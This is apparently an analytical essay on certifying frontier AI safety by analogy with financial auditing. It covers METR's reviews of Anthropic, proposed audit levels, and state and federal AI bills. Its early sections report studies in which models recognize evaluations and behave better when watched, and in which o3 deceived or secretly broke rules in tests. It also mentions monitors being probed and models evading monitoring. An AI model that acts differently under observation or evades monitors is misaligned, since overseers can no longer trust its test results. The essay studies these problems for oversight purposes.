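Auditors test a sample of transactions and draw conclusions about the rest. AI developers do the same with prompts, but sampling gives less assurance when a single failure could be serious. If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent (the usual 95 percent confidence limit, from solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05). At that rate, a model that handles 10 million requests a day would fail 30,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, which they almost never are.

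A model may also recognize a test and behave differently, whereas an invoice stays the same when an auditor examines it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which models classified 1,000 transcripts as tests or real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

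Models sometimes behave better when they recognize a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 not to deceive or secretly break rules, and the share of tests in which it did so fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. It misbehaved more when the researchers removed such remarks from its written reasoning, and less when they added them. So some of the improvement probably came from the model recognizing that it might be in a test, though the experiment can't show how much. Although o3 is now an old model, newer models are unlikely to be worse at recognizing tests.

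*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues more broadly that developers and their models learn what evaluators look for, so test results diverge from behavior in use. The essay overstates this by suggesting that models adapt during testing, when a finished model's parameters don't normally change. But developers do retrain models and pick the versions that score best, so a weaker version of the argument holds even for a model that never recognizes a test.

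These problems don't make all test results equally doubtful. If a model writes a working cyberattack during a test, it has that skill, unless it had seen the answer before. If it fails, it may lack the skill, but the testers may also have prompted it poorly, or it may have held back. In tests of good conduct, by contrast, a failure is more informative than a pass. Someone certifying a model as safe would therefore rely mostly on the weaker evidence, which is that the model didn't show dangerous skills or misbehave when tested.

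Test results also go out of date faster than accounts do. A balance sheet describes a company's finances on a single date, so later changes don't make it inaccurate. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They propose attaching conditions to each finding and withdrawing it automatically when those conditions no longer hold. A quarterly safety certificate would need a similar provision.

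### What AI can borrow

AI standards are arguably further along than all this suggests, because much of what a developer must control is not specific to AI. For example, a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Protecting valuable files is an old problem with detailed standards. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) applies that experience to AI and defines five security levels, based on how capable an attacker the developer must be able to stop.

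Accountants already examine controls of this kind. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on a technology company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. The AICPA wrote the criteria, and in 2017 it aligned them with the 17 principles in COSO's revised framework. If a developer requires two people to approve every copy of a model's weights, an auditor can list the year's copies and look for the approvals, much as the pump maker's accountant compared invoices with shipping records. An auditor can also check controls for reporting incidents, keeping test records, and making sure that the person who approves a release doesn't earn a bonus for releasing early.

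Other safety standards also work without measuring the final risk. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody could confirm that by flying, because a billion hours is over 100,000 years. For an aircraft's software, regulators rely largely on evidence that its makers specified, wrote and checked it with enough rigor. By that reasoning, the focus on process in ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU code is justified.

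The comparison with aircraft is limited because no one can write a full specification for a general-purpose model, whereas engineers can write down what flight software should do and check each requirement. Regulators also know from decades of flights that this method works, but AI developers have not followed any safety process long enough to know whether it prevents disasters.

COSO's critics faced a similar problem in 1992, when they found no accepted way to grade faults in a company's controls over operations or legal compliance. Faults in controls over model weights are fairly easy to grade because everyone agrees that a stolen model is a serious loss, but faults in a developer's tests for dangerous behavior are much harder. If the testers left out a category of prompts, or the model detected that it was being tested, the developer would have to work out what dangerous behavior the tests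 could have missed before grading the fault.

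## Who can check AI safety claims, and who would check the checkers?

Anyone can test a public AI model, but outsiders can't see the versions a developer uses internally, the test results it chose not to publish, or how it decided to release the model. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed that independent auditors examine this non-public information and report on whether a developer's safety claims are true. They called this frontier AI auditing and took many of its ideas from financial auditing.

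They wanted auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one system can mislead people about the rest of the company. An auditor might correctly find that a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, but the developer's own engineers might use the same model with fewer safeguards. The developer might also relax a filter a week after the audit, or protect the chatbot well but keep the model's weights on a poorly secured server.

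### Four levels of assurance

Accountants already distinguish an audit, which aims to provide reasonable assurance, from a cheaper review, which provides only limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI, which differ mainly in how much the auditor accepts without checking.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost | Ready |
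|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| 2. Moderate | Months. Partial access to the workings of key systems, computing records, and interviews across the company | That the company isn't lying and the samples are typical | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | First half of 2026 |
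| 3. High | Years. Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring tools work | Tampering with those tools, or collusion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Almost nothing | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

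The level limits what an auditor can conclude. At level 1, the auditor might report that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, though a more skilled tester might have got such help from it. At level 2, the auditor could report having rerun the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. The auditor could rule out large undisclosed training runs only at level 3.

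In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that level 1 was the highest level reached in current practice. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, partly because it is technically hard to account for everything a company does with its computers. The dates they gave for those levels assume that serious investment starts soon.

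Money is probably not the main obstacle. Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit in 2000, well above these very rough estimates for even the highest level.

Brundage and colleagues took from financial auditing the distinction between error and fraud, which separates the two lower levels from the two higher ones. They also took the principle that an auditor should draw an unfavorable conclusion when a client refuses access without good reason. They drew warnings from the field as well. Auditors can follow procedures while missing the larger problem, and the public tends to think an audit guarantees there is no fraud.

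They also cite Enron and Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Enron doesn't quite fit, because its fees were less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, although they mattered a great deal to the firm's Houston office. The warning fits AI better, because an auditor that specializes in the handful of frontier developers can't spread its income over hundreds of clients.

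Several of the 48 authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, so they have some interest in more demand for audits.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, evaluates frontier models, and its work is the nearest thing to such an audit so far. Since October 2025, it has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assurances, much as financial auditors ask managers to confirm in writing that they have withheld nothing important. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits.

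METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May 2026, it judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, among other things, and thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

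The terms of these reviews could be restrictive. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

METR had much more access for its next assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks inside the company, ending in late October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. That comes to about 1,100 hours at 40 hours a week. Price Waterhouse spent 21,000 hours auditing McKesson & Robbins in 1937, though METR was investigating one question rather than a whole company's accounts.

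METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

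Inside access changed the figure somewhat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's earlier published estimate was about 1.7 and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9.

METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public version, in which Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

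Anthropic's public statement may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a Sarbanes-Oxley certification also covers material omissions. A chief financial officer who wrote privately that losses had plausibly reached a limit, then told investors they had not yet reached it, would have trouble signing one.

The understatement mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

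Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

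### How this compares with an auditor's opinion

| Step | Audit of a US public company | METR's November work at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and payment | The audit committee hires the auditor, and the company pays | Anthropic granted access. METR took no fee but received free use of Anthropic's models |
| Claim under review | The company's full annual accounts | One section of the August risk report, plus METR's own estimate of the acceleration |
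| Yardstick | GAAP | Anthropic's own threshold, and Anthropic's version of a capability index |
| Evidence | Whatever auditing standards require | Whatever Anthropic agreed to show |
| Conclusion | Reasonable assurance that the accounts are fairly presented | A probable doubling, with wide uncertainty |
| Publication | The company files the auditor's report with its accounts | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
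| Check on the reviewer | PCAOB inspections, lawsuits and loss of registration | METR's reputation and its own conflict-of-interest policy |

Investors never see a financial auditor's working papers either. They can rely on the audit opinion because the auditor had to follow published standards, and because PCAOB inspectors can read the papers and punish bad work. No regulator inspects METR's work this way. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment. That would let outsiders check this one report, but it is a poor substitute for routine inspection.

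A check that Anthropic canceled is harder to reconcile with auditing practice. METR had planned to verify how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped the plan midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. A financial auditor who can't get evidence on something material must qualify the opinion or refuse to give one. METR disclosed what had happened, but nothing required it to do more.

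The November assessment looks more like level 2 than level 1 in length and access. But it covered only one question, so it was not a level 2 audit of Anthropic.

### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

METR is funded by donations, and its *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI let one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spend three weeks attacking the system that monitors its internal AI agents. The two found several new vulnerabilities. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers have fixed problems these tests uncovered.

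METR relies on donations, so it avoids the audit fee, the accounting profession's oldest conflict of interest, but it still depends on developers for access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, September 2026) argued that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that the company could end the arrangement whenever it liked. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research center with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

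The November assessment involved another conflict of interest. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without the conflict to review that person's work.

METR then published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, which is decent evidence against the suspicion that METR would only shield the company from criticism. But this doesn't answer Gyges's objection about power. METR itself noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

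AI evaluators have no enforced common code of conduct. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators typically worked under custom, confidential contracts, and that developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of evaluations. The researchers also saw early progress in the new AI Evaluator Forum and in best practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic has published its own criteria, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. These criteria are sensible, but a company shouldn't define what makes its own auditor independent.

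The closest thing to a professional standard is ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, but it was written for a different purpose. It sets requirements, including auditor competence, for firms that certify companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. A firm could meet these requirements and still be unable to tell whether a model was hiding a dangerous skill.

### Would two evaluators agree?

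If evaluators could measure safety reliably, two independent teams examining the same system should reach similar conclusions. There is little public evidence on whether they would, and METR's figures suggest that they might not. Working mostly with one set of data, METR got estimates of Anthropic's acceleration that ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on its analysis choices. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. A second team might have favored different choices and reported a figure near either end of the range.

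Anthropic's private estimate of just under 2 was close to METR's, but both relied on Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Results from tests that involve attacking a model are also hard to compare because they depend heavily on the attacker's skill. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access.

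A developer could test fairly cheaply whether evaluators agree by giving two of them the same model and the same questions, and publishing both answers. METR has already tried something related. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. This can make the companies easier to compare, but it can't show whether another evaluator would have agreed with METR.

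### Proposals for supervising the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" similar to the PCAOB. This nonprofit would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. At level 3, someone other than the developer would have to pay them. Private auditors would still do most of the audits, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would also rely on private verifiers and license them.

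*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixed standards are harmful because they multiply, contradict one another and soon go out of date. In 2023, for example, a program called AutoGPT began chaining calls to a language model to carry out multi-step plans, which audits of the underlying model had not tested for. Manheim and colleagues would prefer a permanent board that keeps revising audit methods and looks at a developer's culture and working practices as well as its models.

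Accountants also ended up with a permanent board, and the argument for one in AI is strong, but the argument against writing fixed standards in the meantime is weaker. The 1939 rules on stock counts and letters to customers were crude, but either could have exposed the McKesson & Robbins fraud. A permanent board can also be slow, as when the FASB took until 2003 to replace a 3 percent test that dated from about 1990.

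In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of body in his essay "A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age." Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, describes a US-led organization that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if needed. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026) adds that the industry would fund the proposed organization, technical experts would staff it and the US government would oversee it.

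FINRA supervises brokers directly, whereas the PCAOB supervises the accountants who check other companies. Like FINRA, Hassabis's organization would check developers itself, and the government would have to check the organization. Vetting models before release would also be too late for some risks. METR argued in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before its public release, and its November findings concerned what models were already doing inside Anthropic.

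An industry can fund its supervisor without controlling it if the law makes payment compulsory, as it does for the PCAOB. Hassabis's plan would need a similar rule to stop a developer from withholding money after an unwelcome verdict. Capture could still happen through hiring. A supervisor needs people who understand frontier training well enough to question it, and developers want to hire the same people, as the job offer to METR's staff member illustrates.

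Developers also reasonably worry that an auditor who works for several of them could leak one company's methods to another, or that thieves could steal secrets from the auditor. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or on secured devices, and that only some of the team see the most sensitive material. The public would get a redacted report, while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full one. Under this arrangement, a regulator could have read the evidence that Anthropic redacted in November.

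## What do AI laws and bills already make people sign?

No US law yet requires an executive to certify that an AI model is safe. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required a senior officer of each frontier developer to sign a yearly statement of compliance, but the governor vetoed it. Lawmakers have since required developers to publish more about safety, and in Illinois to hire auditors, but they have not required an officer to sign.

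| Law or bill | Status | Yearly outside audit? | Does an officer of the developer sign for compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | No | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | No |
| SB 315, Illinois | Signed in July 2026 | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act, US Congress | Introduced in July 2026 | Yes | No |

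### SB 1047 and the perjury clause

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The law firm ZwillGen lists the bill's main requirements: safety procedures before training, the ability to shut a model down completely, incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly outside audit.

For most of its history, the bill also required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the developer had complied. In California, perjury is willfully stating as true something material that is known to be false, and it is punishable by up to four years in prison.

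Startup investors, including Y Combinator, warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how someone might misuse a model. Wiener replied that an honest mistake is not perjury. He was mostly right, but California's penal code treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker doesn't know to be true the same as a statement the speaker knows to be false. An officer certifying that a model met a vague safety standard might well not know whether it did. The section 302 certificate largely avoids this problem, because officers certify only that the report is accurate to their knowledge.

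In August 2024 an Assembly committee replaced the criminal penalty with civil ones. Wiener said opponents had misrepresented the perjury clause. The committee also amended the bill so that developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent the risk of catastrophe, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models did not pose an unreasonable risk. Wiener defended this change by saying that courts had centuries of experience with reasonable care. He also said the amendments met the main concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry.

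The second change mattered more to anyone who would have to sign. Reasonable assurance, which auditors also aim for, concerns the result, while reasonable care concerns what the developer did. Suppose a developer runs every test that experts recommend and still can't rule out that its model would help someone make a biological weapon. The developer may have taken reasonable care, but it can't honestly give reasonable assurance. An officer can find out what his company did, so he can certify reasonable care with some confidence. But a careful company might be able to certify this truthfully even if its model is dangerous.

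The final bill kept the signed statement, which would have gone to the state attorney general. The developer would have had to assess the harms the model might cause and the chance that its safety plan would fail to prevent them. It would also have had to describe how the signing officer checked compliance, including what they read, what tests supported the statement and which outsiders they relied on. Sarbanes-Oxley certificates contain no such description. Every officer signs the same words, so an investor can't tell from the certificate how carefully an officer checked the evidence.

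Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He thought the bill could give the public a false sense of security. These objections concern the bill's scope, so the veto is poor evidence about whether a signed statement would have been workable.

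### The three state laws

Newsom commissioned an expert report after the veto, and Wiener drew on it for SB 53. Newsom signed that bill exactly a year after the veto. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

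Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarizing its assessment of catastrophic risk. According to METR (2026), the law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 people dead or injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Ziosi explains that the purpose is partly to produce evidence for later policy, because lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work.

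SB 53 also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. The ban could cover a chief executive's interview, because it isn't limited to official reports. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can sue, and only the company can be made to pay, up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

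New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025 that, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks. New York later overhauled the law, and the remaining differences from California's are small. According to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, the main ones are that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and can fine them up to $3 million for repeat violations.

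Illinois's SB 315 closely mirrors the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls it the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. According to KPMG, large frontier developers must have an independent audit of their compliance every year. The auditor checks whether the developer kept its promises, so a developer that promised little could pass easily.

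AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. An officer's certificate would also change what an officer had to do before signing. Under the state laws, if a company publishes a false safety report that its chief executive never read, the company may pay a fine, but no executive has broken a personal duty to find out whether the report was true.

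### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on July 23, 2026, with sponsors from both parties. He drew it from a broader AI bill, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the same day, and it had gone no further by September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

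The bill borrows a good deal of language from accounting. The text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), creates two layers of checking:

- **A yearly compliance audit** applies to developers with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially followed its own safety framework, and assesses its internal controls.
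- **Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier** applies to developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period. The verifier reports at least every six months on whether the framework and safeguards are adequate.

Several people would have to sign, but none of them works for the developer.

| Who signs | What they sign | Consequence in the bill if it is false |
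|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor | The results of the compliance audit | None stated |
| Verifier's responsible official | That the report is accurate and omits nothing material, and that the verifier was qualified, had no conflicts of interest and followed the rules | The verifier can lose its license |
| The same official | An opinion on whether the developer's planned fixes are adequate | The verifier can lose its license |
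| The developer's executives | Nothing | The company can pay up to $1 million per violation per day for false statements in certain reports |

The description of the audit report closely follows SB 1047's, including the lead auditor's signature, but the sponsors left out SB 1047's statement by a company officer. The closest substitute is a registration form on which the developer must name a contact person for inquiries.

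The secretary of commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who willfully violated such an order, or directed someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years. This is the only criminal penalty, and it does not cover lying.

A general federal statute already makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and willfully make a material false statement to a federal agency. It would apply to the reports that developers and verifiers send to the Commerce Department. But dozens of people might have worked on a developer's report, and prosecutors would have to show who made the false statement and what that person knew. A required signature would at least establish who made the statement.

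Verifiers would have unusual protection from lawsuits. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. A much greater threat would be losing their license, which would happen if a model they had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless they had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report every fault they find. Managers reporting on their own financial controls have often had the opposite incentive, because admitting a weakness gave plaintiffs evidence against them.

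The bill doesn't define two of the accounting terms it borrows. The compliance auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods," and the verifier must report any "material weakness" in achieving acceptable levels of risk mitigation. An accountant can judge a material weakness by the size of the error it could let into the accounts, but a verifier would have to use the bill's definition of acceptable mitigation, which requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

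Suppose a model will bring $50 billion of benefits but could cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of that disaster is 1 in 1,000, which makes the expected loss $10 billion, and fails if the chance is 1 in 100, which makes it $100 billion. Two verifiers could easily differ by a factor of ten on the probability of something that has never happened. One would then report a material weakness and the other would not, though both could certify their reports in good faith.

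The bill would also bar states from enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on developers in disclosure, auditing or incident reporting, which probably covers most of the three state laws. It would probably also stop a state from requiring executives to certify a safety report, since such a certificate would be a disclosure about how the company manages risk. The FRONTIER Act is weaker than California's law in one respect, because its main ban covers only knowing falsehoods in the reports that accompany new models, while California bars misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them.

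### Safety claims in securities filings

Executives already sign for some claims about AI safety, because securities law makes them responsible for what their companies tell investors. One example is Anthropic, whose registration statement the SEC declared effective on November 18, 2026. The company priced 980 million shares at $83 each that day (Anthropic, 2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

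The filing contained many claims about safety. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, describes a founders' letter about holding back Anthropic's most capable model until it had built satisfactory safeguards. He also lists more specific admissions: Anthropic's models have behaved differently when they detected a test, its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment, and it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code.

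An amendment in early November added text on AI safety, according to Rijo. In a later amendment, on November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. However, it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, the chief executive, the chief financial officer, the chief accounting officer and a majority of the directors must sign a registration statement. If it contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has almost no defense, but an officer or director can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was true.

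The potential damages are far larger than any fine under the state AI laws. If the shares fell from $83 to $60 because a safety claim turned out to be false, buyers could recover up to $23 a share. That would total about $22.5 billion if every share in the offering qualified, but in practice the total would be lower because buyers must trace their shares to the offering and the company can attribute part of the fall to other causes.

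Hardly anyone outside the company has vouched for the safety claims. The independent accountant's opinion covers only the financial statements. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate. The banks that sold the shares can also be liable, so they had reason to check what they could. But they have no standard for checking whether a model is safe.

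Much of what a developer tells investors about safety is also opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not a false statement just because it proves wrong. Investors can still sue if the company didn't believe the opinion or misled them by omitting facts about its basis. A company that calls its models low-risk without having tested them might be liable for such an omission. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the October filing played down the danger "quite a lot." But it is hard to sue over emphasis when the filing also mentions existential risk.

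A company is easier to sue if it describes something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California revived a suit against Alphabet, Google's parent, which had not told investors about a privacy flaw it had already found in Google+. Anthropic took less legal risk when it wrote that its models have already behaved differently when being tested.

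A registration statement doesn't include Sarbanes-Oxley certificates, which come with the quarterly and annual reports a company files afterward.

| | Registration statement | Section 302 certificates on later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Chief executive, finance chief, chief accounting officer and most directors | Chief executive and finance chief, each on a separate certificate |
| What the signer states | Nothing beyond the document itself | That he reviewed the report, knows of no material falsehood and evaluated the disclosure controls |
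| What investors must prove | A material falsehood or omission | Usually also that the defendant knew or was reckless, and that investors relied on it |
| Predictions | No special protection in a first public offering | Protected if the company labels them and warns of the main risks |

So an investor may find it harder to win a lawsuit over a false safety claim in an annual report than over the same claim in the registration statement, even though two executives must personally certify the annual report. The executives still certify more in the annual report, because they must vouch for how information reaches them. Anthropic's executives will probably sign their first certificates with the annual report for 2026, due early in 2027. SEC rules let a newly public company wait until its second annual report to assess its internal control over financial reporting.

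Disclosure controls could matter a good deal for AI safety because they cover more than financial information. Suppose a safety team finds that a model can evade the company's monitoring, and investors would care because the finding could delay a major product. Good disclosure controls should get that finding to the chief executive before he signs. Gadinis thinks monitoring is Anthropic's weakest area. He points out that in corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew about the problem well before outsiders did.

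But securities law protects investors, so a flaw that endangers the public without threatening the company's business might not be material. The law also punishes misleading claims rather than dangerous products. Gadinis contrasts Anthropic's prospectus with the one SpaceX filed in June after absorbing Elon Musk's xAI. SpaceX's prospectus presented the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of the chatbot Grok as giving users more flexibility. A company that promises little about safety gives investors less to sue over, so the threat of lawsuits may encourage developers to say less.

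### A Sarbanes-Oxley for AI

The February 2026 preprint *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* proposes a purpose-built certificate. It argues that AI companies resemble public companies before 2002 because they know much more than outsiders do, profit from favorable reports, and write those reports themselves with no one required to check them. The proposal would copy personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls from the 2002 Act.

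The preprint objects that companies now report on their models' capabilities, safety evaluation results and readiness for release without anyone being personally liable for misrepresentation. Executives would presumably have to sign for all three. This objection is a little too broad, since officers of listed companies can already be liable for misleading investors about any of them. It is fairer for private companies, which file no periodic reports, and for harm to users, who can't sue as shareholders.

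Some of the three claims are easier to sign than others. An executive could certify that the company ran certain tests, published all the results and obtained the stated scores, and an auditor could check each of these against the company's records. An executive who certified that a model was ready for release would be signing an opinion about what will happen when millions of people use it. SB 1047's final version offers a way to make such an opinion more useful. If the executive had to describe what he read, which tests he relied on and who had checked them, readers could judge his reasons even without an agreed standard for the conclusion.

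The preprint also covers more kinds of harm than the laws and bills on catastrophic risk. It cites suicides linked to chatbots, and argues that companies design chatbots to seem human in ways that make users trust them too much. Its proposal would require companies to disclose these design features and forbid them from shifting blame to an AI system by claiming that it is a legal person. That ban would support the certificate, because an executive's signature would mean much less if the company could answer a lawsuit by blaming the model.

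## Can a duty to certify come before the standards?

Lawmakers could require an AI developer's chief executive to certify safety next year, or they could wait for better standards to certify against. Waiting is fairer to the executive, but it leaves the public without whatever protection certification would have provided in the meantime.

### The case for waiting

The best argument for waiting until standards exist is fair notice. In the United States, a criminal law must be clear enough for an ordinary person to know what it forbids. Without a standard that defines "acceptably safe," an executive who has to certify that a model meets that description could go to prison for misinterpreting it.

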